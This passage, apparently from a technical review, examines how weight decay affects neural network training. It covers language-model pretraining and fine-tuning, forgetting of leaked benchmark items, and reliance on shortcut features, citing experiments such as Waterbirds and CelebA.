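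This does not rule out a preference for simple functions, because no simple function fits random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues compared only accuracy for the neural networks. They did compare weight norms for a model that is linear in its weights and was trained to fit MNIST perfectly. Preprocessing the images raised the smallest weight norm that gave a perfect fit from about 220 to 390, but halved the test error.

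In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) switched decay on or off partway through 200 passes over CIFAR-10. Networks that lost their decay after about 100 passes did as well on test images as networks that kept it throughout. Starting decay only after 50 passes raised test error from 5% to 7%, as much as never using it. The weights kept moving after each switch, so the networks were not stuck. These results count against the idea that decay works by changing which weights minimise the penalised loss, because then only the penalty at the end of training would matter.

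The learning rate explains part of this timing. It fell by 3% per pass, so by the hundredth pass each decay step was about 21 times weaker than at the start. A schedule that lowered the learning rate in a few large steps gave similar results, but it also weakened decay late in training.

Golatkar and colleagues also measured the weight norm and the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is related to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Networks with decay only during the first 50 passes ended with a larger norm than those with decay only from pass 25 to pass 75, but generalised better. Decay raised the trace's peak early in training but hardly changed its final value. Neither a small final norm nor a flat final point therefore explains the benefit of decay in these networks.

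D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) by varying the learning rate. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers with the same λ but different initial learning rates, then finished every run at the same small one. The networks ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised loss, but those that had started with a large learning rate had the lowest test error.

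They explain this by the noise of small batches. As a classifier's loss approaches zero, the gradients vanish and their noise vanishes with them. Decay limits the growth of the weights, so the loss stays above zero and the noise persists. They conjecture that training with this noise behaves, on average, as if it were minimising

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ηs²‖J‖²

where s is the scale of the noise and J contains the slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. (The Jacobian in the K-FAC experiments contained slopes with respect to the inputs.) The last term favours networks whose outputs change little when the weights change, the kind of solution that Schmidhuber's argument about precision calls simple.

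They measured ‖J‖ and test error while varying η and λ on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Settings with the same product ηλ gave similar results on both measures. ‖J‖ fell steadily as ηλ grew, but test error was lowest at ηλ of about 0.005 and rose beyond it. Decay therefore led these networks to solutions that were less sensitive to changes in the weights, although the least sensitive solutions were not the most accurate.

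### Training on text seen only once

Language models usually learn from so much text that they read each passage only once. Because every batch is new, its loss just before the update fairly measures how well the model predicts unseen text. The batch gradient also matches, on average, the gradient of the loss on unseen text, so training lowers that loss directly and the model has little chance to overfit.

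D'Angelo and colleagues showed the transition with ResNet-18 and a large set of synthetic CIFAR-like images. They fixed the amount of training and varied the number of distinct images from 10,000, seen 500 times each, to 5 million, seen once each. With few images, the network fitted its training data perfectly with or without decay, and decay lowered the test error. With 5 million images, the difference between training and test error disappeared, but decay still gave slightly better results.

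The Gaussian prior makes little sense for a language model trained on billions of tokens (words or pieces of words). With 20 billion tokens and λ = 0.1, the formula σ² = 1/(λN) gives a standard deviation of about 0.00002. Weights in a layer with 1,000 inputs usually start more than a thousand times larger than that. AdamW already breaks the correspondence between weight decay and a Gaussian prior, but a mismatch this large shows that people don't choose λ = 0.1 to express a belief about the weights.

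Decay helps the optimiser in this setting. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights, and those with λ = 0.1 or 0.3 reached a lower final training loss than the model without decay. They attribute the gain to the effective learning rate, which for Adam is η/‖w‖ instead of η/‖w‖², because Adam's steps have about the same length regardless of gradient size.

To test this, they trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate at every step so that η/‖w‖ matched that of the run with decay. The two loss curves were almost the same throughout training. In this experiment, small weights affected the loss only through the effective learning rate.

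A higher effective learning rate moves the weights away from their random initialization sooner but makes each step noisier. This explains why models with decay often have a worse loss than models without it for most of training, but a better loss near the end, when the schedule lowers the learning rate and the noise shrinks.

Decay also stabilized training with low-precision numbers, which a different schedule could not do. Engineers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers, which keep far fewer digits than 32-bit numbers. With the 16-bit format and η = 0.001, all three runs without decay had sudden jumps in the loss late in training and never recovered. Either decay or 32-bit arithmetic prevented the jumps. D'Angelo and colleagues compared losses, weight norms and stability in their language models, but not the complexity of what the models had learned.

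### How much the loss changes

A small sweep in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that one-pass training can depend very little on λ. The sweep used AdamW with six values of λ to train a language model with 130 million weights on 2.6 billion tokens.

| λ | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.112 |
| 0.01 | 3.110 |
| 0.05 | 3.103 |
| 0.1 | 3.100 |
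| 0.2 | 3.096 |
| 0.5 | 3.106 |

The best value lowered the loss by about 0.5%. The sweep measured validation loss alone.

He, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDecay*, found larger gains on the same collection of web text. The best uniform decay lowered perplexity from 33.2 to 32.4 in a model with 60 million weights, and from 16.1 to 14.7 in one with a billion. In the larger model, the loss fell by about 0.09, or 3.4%. They used λ values of only 0.000001 to 0.00001 and describe the optimiser as Adam. Decoupled decay this weak would be too small to matter, since it would shrink a weight by at most 0.1% in 100,000 steps. The gains suggest that they used an L2 penalty inside Adam, where division by small gradients makes the penalty much stronger. If so, the two sweeps tested different methods.

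They also examined the singular values of the weight matrices. In the query and key matrices, a few singular values were much larger than the rest, while those of the feed-forward matrices were more even. Using weaker decay on the query and key matrices and stronger decay on the feed-forward matrices lowered perplexity a little further, to 14.55 in the largest model. Singular values reflect the structure of the matrices and don't measure the complexity of the function.

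Decay can matter more with other optimisers. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared two versions of Muon on models with 124, 210 and 720 million weights. The version that applied decay to all the weights had a much lower validation loss at every size. Decay may not account for the whole difference, because the versions also had different settings to tune. The comparison covered only loss.

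Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, used hundreds of models to work out how the best λ changes with scale. They start from the view of AdamW's weights as a moving average over about 1/(ηλ) steps, and divide this length by the total number of steps S. The best fraction turned out to be roughly one over the square root of the number of tokens per parameter, where the parameters are the model's trainable numbers. For a model with T tokens per parameter, this gives

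λ ≈ √T/(ηS)

Glentis and colleagues trained their model on 20 tokens per parameter over about 5,000 steps with η = 0.003, for which the rule gives λ ≈ 0.3. In their sweep, the loss was lowest at λ = 0.2 and the next higher value they tried was 0.5, so the rule is about right.

The rule is hard to reconcile with a Gaussian prior. Doubling the batch size with the same amount of text halves S and doubles the best λ. Bergsma and colleagues observed this for batches from 63 to about 2,000 sequences, but the formula for a Gaussian prior, λ = 1/(Nσ²), does not include batch size. If the amount of text quadruples at a fixed batch size, the best λ halves, whereas a prior of fixed variance would need a quarter of the original λ.

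Tuning λ made little difference to the loss. In a model with 610 million weights, replacing the default λ = 0.1 with the best value lowered the loss by at most 1.1%. That reduction occurred at the largest batch size, and the loss did not change at the best batch size. The study measured only loss, so it shows how to set λ but not what kind of solution a larger λ produces.

### Training repeatedly on the same text

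A language model trained on the same text many times can overfit, so weight decay matters more. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on only 200 million tokens. With standard settings, the validation loss eventually rose as they added passes over the data, and the largest model did worse than one with 600 million weights.

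They then tuned λ, the learning rate η and the number of passes together. The best λ was 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, compared with the usual 0.1. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The larger models used a smaller η, and the product ηλ stayed between 0.0024 and 0.0048 at every size. Much of the rise in λ therefore made up for the lower η, as expected from the moving-average view.

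These results limit D'Angelo and colleagues' conclusion that decay is seldom valuable as an explicit regulariser. Strong decay clearly helped a model with seven weights per token of text by reducing overfitting. Kim and colleagues also found that averaging the predictions of several models worked best when each model trained for longer with weaker decay. Each model overfitted more, but averaging partly cancelled their errors. Kim and colleagues report losses and benchmark scores, so their work does not show whether the strongly decayed models computed simpler functions.

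Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that the need for heavy decay depends on the batch size. For a model with 1.5 billion weights and a billion tokens of text, a batch of 64 sequences gave the lowest loss, 2.977, compared with 3.124 for a batch of 512. With batches of 64, λ = 0.3 was best after one pass and still best after 20. Tuning λ mattered more for large batches and for models with less text per weight. Min suggests that the noise of small batches acts as a regulariser, which would reduce the need for decay.

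Kim and colleagues used a small batch, so batch size alone cannot explain why they needed a λ ten times larger. Their largest model had about a fifth as much text per weight as Min's, and they trained on the text in the same order on every pass. Min found that fixing the order raised the loss from 2.977 to 3.011, while cutting the documents into new sequences for each pass lowered it to 2.971.

Min also tested decay on the embedding matrix, which many recipes leave out. Using one shared matrix for the embeddings and the output made no difference at the best batch size. Applying decay to the shared matrix lowered the loss from 2.971 to 2.946 and moved the best stopping point from 24 to 32 passes. The experiments measure overfitting by the gap between training and validation loss, but they do not measure the solution's complexity.

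### After fine-tuning

Developers usually pretrain a language model on general text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on particular tasks. The loss at the end of pretraining therefore doesn't tell them everything they want to know. Han and colleagues asked how the decay used in pretraining affects what the model can learn afterwards, which they call its plasticity.

They pretrained models from two families, Llama-2 and OLMo-2, with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained four groups of models on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, and one group on 140. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks. Six involved step-by-step reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, five tested language understanding and common sense, and one trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The table compares the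 λ that gave the lowest validation loss after pretraining to the λ that gave the best average result on the six reasoning tasks.

| Model | Weights | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for validation loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 | 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 | 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 | 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
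| OLMo-2 | 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The values for the largest Llama-2 model and for the last row are rough, because Han and colleagues tried only three and four values of λ, respectively. For the two OLMo-2 groups, Bergsma and colleagues' rule predicts that λ of about 0.8 and 0.3 would be best for validation loss, while the table gives 0.6 and 0.1. The gap between 0.3 and 0.1 may come partly from the schedule, which held the learning rate near its peak for longer and so strengthened the effect of each λ.

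In language models pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter, stronger decay raised the validation loss from 2.609 at λ = 0.1 to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. After fine-tuning, however, the two models with stronger decay did better on the reasoning tasks, so choosing λ by validation loss would have picked the worst of the three for those tasks.

Han and colleagues checked whether other settings could explain the result. They varied the learning rate in pretraining, and the learning rate, decay and batch size in fine-tuning, which meant fine-tuning 270 more models. Models with stronger pretraining decay still did better. Because only λ differed within each comparison, this is good evidence that decay caused the improvement, at least for models of this size.

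The explanation for the improvement is less certain. Han and colleagues looked at three properties of the pretrained models:

- Linear separability. They recorded the activities inside a model as it read film reviews or news articles, and trained a simple linear classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones, or one news topic from another. Stronger decay generally made these classifiers more accurate, in every layer and every model group. Models with more accurate classifiers also did better after fine-tuning.
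- Attention rank. Unlike the key-query product, whose rank fell by about half, the value-output product stayed close to full rank at λ = 1. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-output product collapsed above λ = 1, and performance dropped sharply with it.
- Overfitting. They compared the finished model's loss on its own training text with its loss on new text. In the OLMo-2 models with 20 tokens per parameter, this gap shrank steadily as λ rose.

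These measurements go beyond performance, but each covers only one aspect of complexity. A linear classifier shows how easily a property can be read from the model's activities, and this could become easier while the model as a whole becomes more complex. Rank describes single matrices. The gap between the two losses shows how much the model retains about the particular passages it read. This comes closest to description length, since details that do not help with new text make the description longer.

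Han and colleagues stress that they showed only a correlation between the three properties and plasticity, because they could not change one property while holding the others fixed. They also warn that the results may not hold for larger models, longer training, or training other than the fine-tuning they tested.

### Forgetting

The third finding implies that a model can remember parts of its training text even after seeing them only once. If benchmark questions leak into that text, the model may answer them from memory. According to Han and colleagues, Bordt and colleagues (2025) found that weight decay increases forgetting of these questions. This result concerns the model's memory of particular items, not the complexity of the function it computes.

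The moving-average view suggests why this happens. The OLMo-2 model with 20 tokens per parameter trained for about 14,300 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0004. Given its learning-rate schedule, decay alone would leave about three quarters of an early update in the final weights if λ = 0.1, but only about 5% if λ = 1. Later text keeps reinforcing what the model knows about grammar or common facts, but not what it learned from a question that appeared once.

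Decay shrinks the weights that store a useful fact seen only once in training just as it shrinks those that store a leaked test question, so it can make a model forget both. In the OLMo-2 models with 140 tokens per parameter, average accuracy on five general benchmarks before fine-tuning was 61% at λ = 0.1, 60% at 0.3 and 56% at 1.0. Han and colleagues also found that the models that learned new tasks best sometimes lost more of their earlier performance during fine-tuning.

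## Whether stronger decay favours shortcuts

Most of the experiments above tested networks on the same kind of data they had trained on. A network can do well on such data by using a shortcut, an easy feature that predicts the label in training but fails elsewhere. If most photographs of boats show blue water, a classifier can recognise boats by the blue and then fail on a boat in a dry dock. Shortcuts are often simple, so if decay favours simple functions, stronger decay might make networks rely on shortcuts more.

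### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. They called a feature simpler if it took fewer straight cuts to separate the classes with it. In one dataset, every image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. Four standard image classifiers learned to use only the digit. Shuffling the photographs among the test images did not affect their accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. One of them told the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

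Shah and colleagues found that networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was a worse predictor. In data with 50 inputs, one input separated the classes with a single cut but was right only 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 was always right but needed six cuts. Fully connected networks used only the 95% feature, although they reached about 100% accuracy when it was removed from the data.

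Weight decay neither caused this preference nor removed it. Their proof that a small network learns only the simplest feature assumes training without a penalty. In experiments, the networks relied on the simplest feature whether λ was 0.0001 or 0.01. On the data with the 95% feature, values above 0.0005 kept training and test accuracy at 95% even after 10 million updates. Decay stopped the networks from memorising the exceptions but did not make the networks use the better features.

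A preference for small weights does not by itself favour using a single feature. In the earlier valley example, decay moves the weights from (2, 0), which uses one input, to (1, 1), which uses both. Shortcuts are more likely caused by the order in which a network learns features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a task based on exclusive OR, the shortcut competes with the real feature and eventually suppresses it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data, in which features are easy to define.

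### How a penalty moves weight onto a shortcut

When the shortcut and the real feature are correlated, an L2 penalty can create reliance on the shortcut. Suppose the target equals a core feature, a shortcut has a correlation of 0.8 with it, and both have mean zero and variance 1. A linear model with one weight for each minimises half the average squared error plus the L2 penalty. With plenty of data, the weights are

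core weight = (0.36 + λ)/((1 + λ)² − 0.64)

shortcut weight = 0.8λ/((1 + λ)² − 0.64)

| λ | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Shortcut weight / core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.77 |

The shrinkage formula explains this. The loss has curvature 1.8 along the direction in which both weights rise together, and 0.2 along the direction in which one rises and the other falls. The penalty shrinks the weights most along the second, flatter direction, which is the only one that distinguishes the core feature from the shortcut, leaving weight that the two features share.

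Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed the same problem with many inputs and limited, noisy data. They measured reliance on the shortcut by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one, such as swapping a boat for a truck while keeping the blue background, and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. In the numerical example, this covariance is 0.8 times the shortcut weight, so it peaks at 0.2 when λ = 0.6.

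They found that reliance on the shortcut is zero on average when there is no penalty and there are more examples than weights. Reliance rises with λ, then disappears when λ is so large that all outputs shrink to zero. Test error on data like the training data first falls as λ rises, because the penalty reduces the effect of noise. They proved that the λ with the lowest test error lies in the range where reliance is still rising, assuming Gaussian inputs, uncorrelated core inputs of equal variance, and enough examples. Choosing λ by this test error therefore selects a model that uses the shortcut, which helps on such data.

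A classifier uses only the sign of the output, which depends on the relative sizes of the weights. In the table, the shortcut's weight relative to the core weight keeps rising with λ, so the fall in reliance at large λ is less reassuring for a classifier.

Bombari and Mondelli also connect a model's reliance on the background to the background's simplicity. A background is easy to learn if it varies mostly along a few directions, which are the sharp directions that the penalty barely shrinks. When they evened out the variation in the backgrounds of 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks, the model relied on the backgrounds less.

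Removing the penalty is not enough to stop a non-linear network from relying on the shortcut. A two-layer ReLU network trained on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks still relied on it substantially at λ close to zero. The proposed explanation uses a simpler network whose first layer stays random. When this network has many more hidden units than there are training examples, it makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a positive penalty, even if its own λ is zero.

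### Accuracy on rare groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested strong decay on three datasets with known shortcuts. They grouped the examples in each dataset by label and shortcut, and reported accuracy on the group where the model did worst.

- Waterbirds pastes photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land.
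- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to say whether their hair is blond. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men.
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, and only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples contain such a word when the second sentence follows from the first.

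They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with a worst-group objective, which minimises the highest loss of any group. They also raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, the two image datasets. (Their penalty lacks our factor of ½, so these values would be twice as large in our notation.) The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Objective | Usual decay | Strong decay |
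|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average loss | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group loss | 76.9% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | Average loss | 41.1% | 37.8% |
| CelebA | Worst-group loss | 41.1% | 86.7% |

With the usual decay, the networks fitted almost every training example, including the rare ones, so ordinary training and the worst-group objective gave similar results. The networks had memorised the rare examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Strong decay made a perfect fit impossible, and the objective then determined which examples the network got wrong. Ordinary training fitted the rare groups poorly, and its accuracy on the worst group of training images fell to 35.7% on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA. With the worst-group objective, these figures were 97.5% and 93.4%, and the accuracy carried over to new images.

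Under ordinary training on CelebA, strong decay raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% while accuracy on the worst group fell, the same trade-off as in regression.

Early stopping can also bring this benefit. It too prevented a perfect fit, and with the worst-group objective it gave 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty brought no improvement, but early stopping with the worst-group objective reached 77.7%, compared with 66.4% without early stopping. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) similarly found that, for several methods that mark which parts of an input a network should ignore, independence from the shortcut depended strongly on weight decay.

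Moderate decay can help rare groups even under ordinary training. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier with a range of λ values. On CelebA, the network without decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 percentage points below the best.

They then retrained only the last layer, on held-out data with groups of equal size, to test how much the other layers had learned about the core feature. The CelebA network trained without decay did best on this test. Decay had changed how the last layer weighted the features but had not improved the features. This is plausible for a network with batch normalisation, where decay can directly restrict the function only in the last layer. Decay clearly improved the features on only one of the four image datasets, a collection of satellite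 photographs.

### The same shortcut under SGD and AdamW

Ortega (2026), in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, trained a small ReLU network to tell the digit 0 from 1 and 2, with extra inputs carrying a signal that matched the label 95% of the time. He reversed the signal at test time. With SGD and an L2 penalty, accuracy on the reversed images fell well below chance as the penalty grew, so a stronger preference for small weights increased reliance on this shortcut.

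With AdamW, the result depended on how he spread the signal over the inputs. He kept the signal's total strength fixed and compared networks at the same training loss.

| Training method | Reversed signal on 4 inputs | Reversed signal on 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with L2 penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| Adam with L2 penalty | 46.4% | 50.6% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% |
| SGD with every weight between −B and B | 76.4% | 20.8% |

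The last row uses the box constraint that Xie and Li derived for AdamW. When the shortcut is spread over 4 inputs, each carries half a unit of signal, so a neuron whose weights are at most B can respond to the shortcut with a strength of at most 4 × ½ × B = 2B. With 196 inputs, each carries 1/14 of a unit, and the limit is 14B. The box constraint therefore limits the response to a concentrated shortcut more than the response to one spread over many inputs. The L2 penalty depends only on the length of the weight vector, which is why SGD gives the same result in both cases.

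The effect has limits. Doubling the signal's strength removed AdamW's disadvantage on the spread-out shortcut, and the differences shrank when the signal agreed with the label only 80 or 90% of the time. The AdamW runs also used λ up to 60, far above the usual 0.1. In a deep network, later layers work on transformed inputs, so a shortcut's pixel layout may matter less.

### Shortcuts and the amount of data

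Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a two-part message, like the one Hinton and van Camp described. Describing the model takes a fixed number of bits, and encoding the labels with its help takes more bits as the dataset grows. A complex model gives the shorter message once the number of examples exceeds

(extra bits to describe the complex model)/(bits it saves per label)

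They tested this with small fully connected networks trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's colour agreed with the label 75% of the time. Encoding each label then takes 0.81 bits if only the colour is used, and none if the shape is used. If the shape rule took 4,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, it would give the shorter total message from about 4,900 examples on. As predicted, the networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had many.

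In another version, the unreliable feature was the complex one, a combination of colour and watermark. The shape predicted the label only 85% of the time because some labels were randomly wrong. Each image also carried one of 100 watermarks, which determined which of two colour codes applied. A network that memorised the watermarks could predict every label from the colour, but it would fail on images with new watermarks. Networks used the shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had more data.

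The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across all settings tested. Marty and colleagues estimated a feature's description length by measuring how quickly similar networks learned that feature in isolation. The experiment therefore shows that learning speed predicts which feature a network uses. This is weaker evidence that networks minimise description length in general.

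Weight decay had almost no effect on these results. The networks trained with AdamW, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001 at every dataset size, so decay alone would shrink a weight by about 1% in 100,000 steps. The early preference for colour must have come mainly from the architecture and the rest of the training procedure.

The formula σ² = 1/(λN) suggests what stronger decay would do, although Marty and colleagues did not test this inference. With a fixed prior variance, the penalty on the summed loss stays constant as N grows, like a model's description length, but with a fixed λ it grows in proportion to N. More data of the same kind would then never justify a complex feature whose penalty initially exceeded the reduction in loss it brought.

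In the linear example, with λ fixed at 0.6, the shortcut has half as much weight as the core feature regardless of the amount of data. If λ is 0.6 at 1,000 examples and then falls in proportion to 1/N, it reaches 0.006 at 100,000 examples, and the shortcut weight drops from 0.25 to 0.013. For networks trained with AdamW or normalisation layers, the formula holds only roughly, so the prediction is much less certain.

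### When the simpler function is worse

Whether decay favours a shortcut depends on which function needs the larger weights and how often the shortcut fails in training. Suppose the reliable function's squared norm is larger by D, and the shortcut fails on a share ε of the training examples, with an extra loss of ℓ on each. The shortcut has the lower penalised loss if

(λ/2)D > εℓ

On Waterbirds, a shortcut that misclassifies the 56 waterbirds on land has ε = 1.2%. A worst-group objective counts those errors in full, as if ε were 1, so by this rough estimate λ could be about 85 times larger before the objective favoured the shortcut. This is consistent with the opposite effects of strong decay under the two objectives. The formula applies only when λ is large enough to matter and the network cannot memorise the exceptions.

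If the reliable function has the smaller norm, D is negative and decay works against the shortcut at any strength. This happens in modular addition, where the general rule needs smaller weights than memorising the table. It probably also happens in the watermark experiment, because memorising 100 patterns should need a larger norm than recognising digits, but nobody varied λ in that experiment.

The sign of D is hard to predict for natural images. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, argue that shortcuts need larger weights, so decay should move networks away from them, but elsewhere in the paper they assume that shortcuts have the smaller norm. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with coloured borders that matched the class 95% of the time, and tested them on images without borders. Accuracy was 58 to 69% for λ up to 0.01, 55 to 58% for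 λ between 0.05 and 0.3, and 26 to 44% for λ of 0.5 and 1. Stronger decay did not help, but part of the drop may have come from networks learning too little of anything. The sweep had no matching runs on images without borders to check this.
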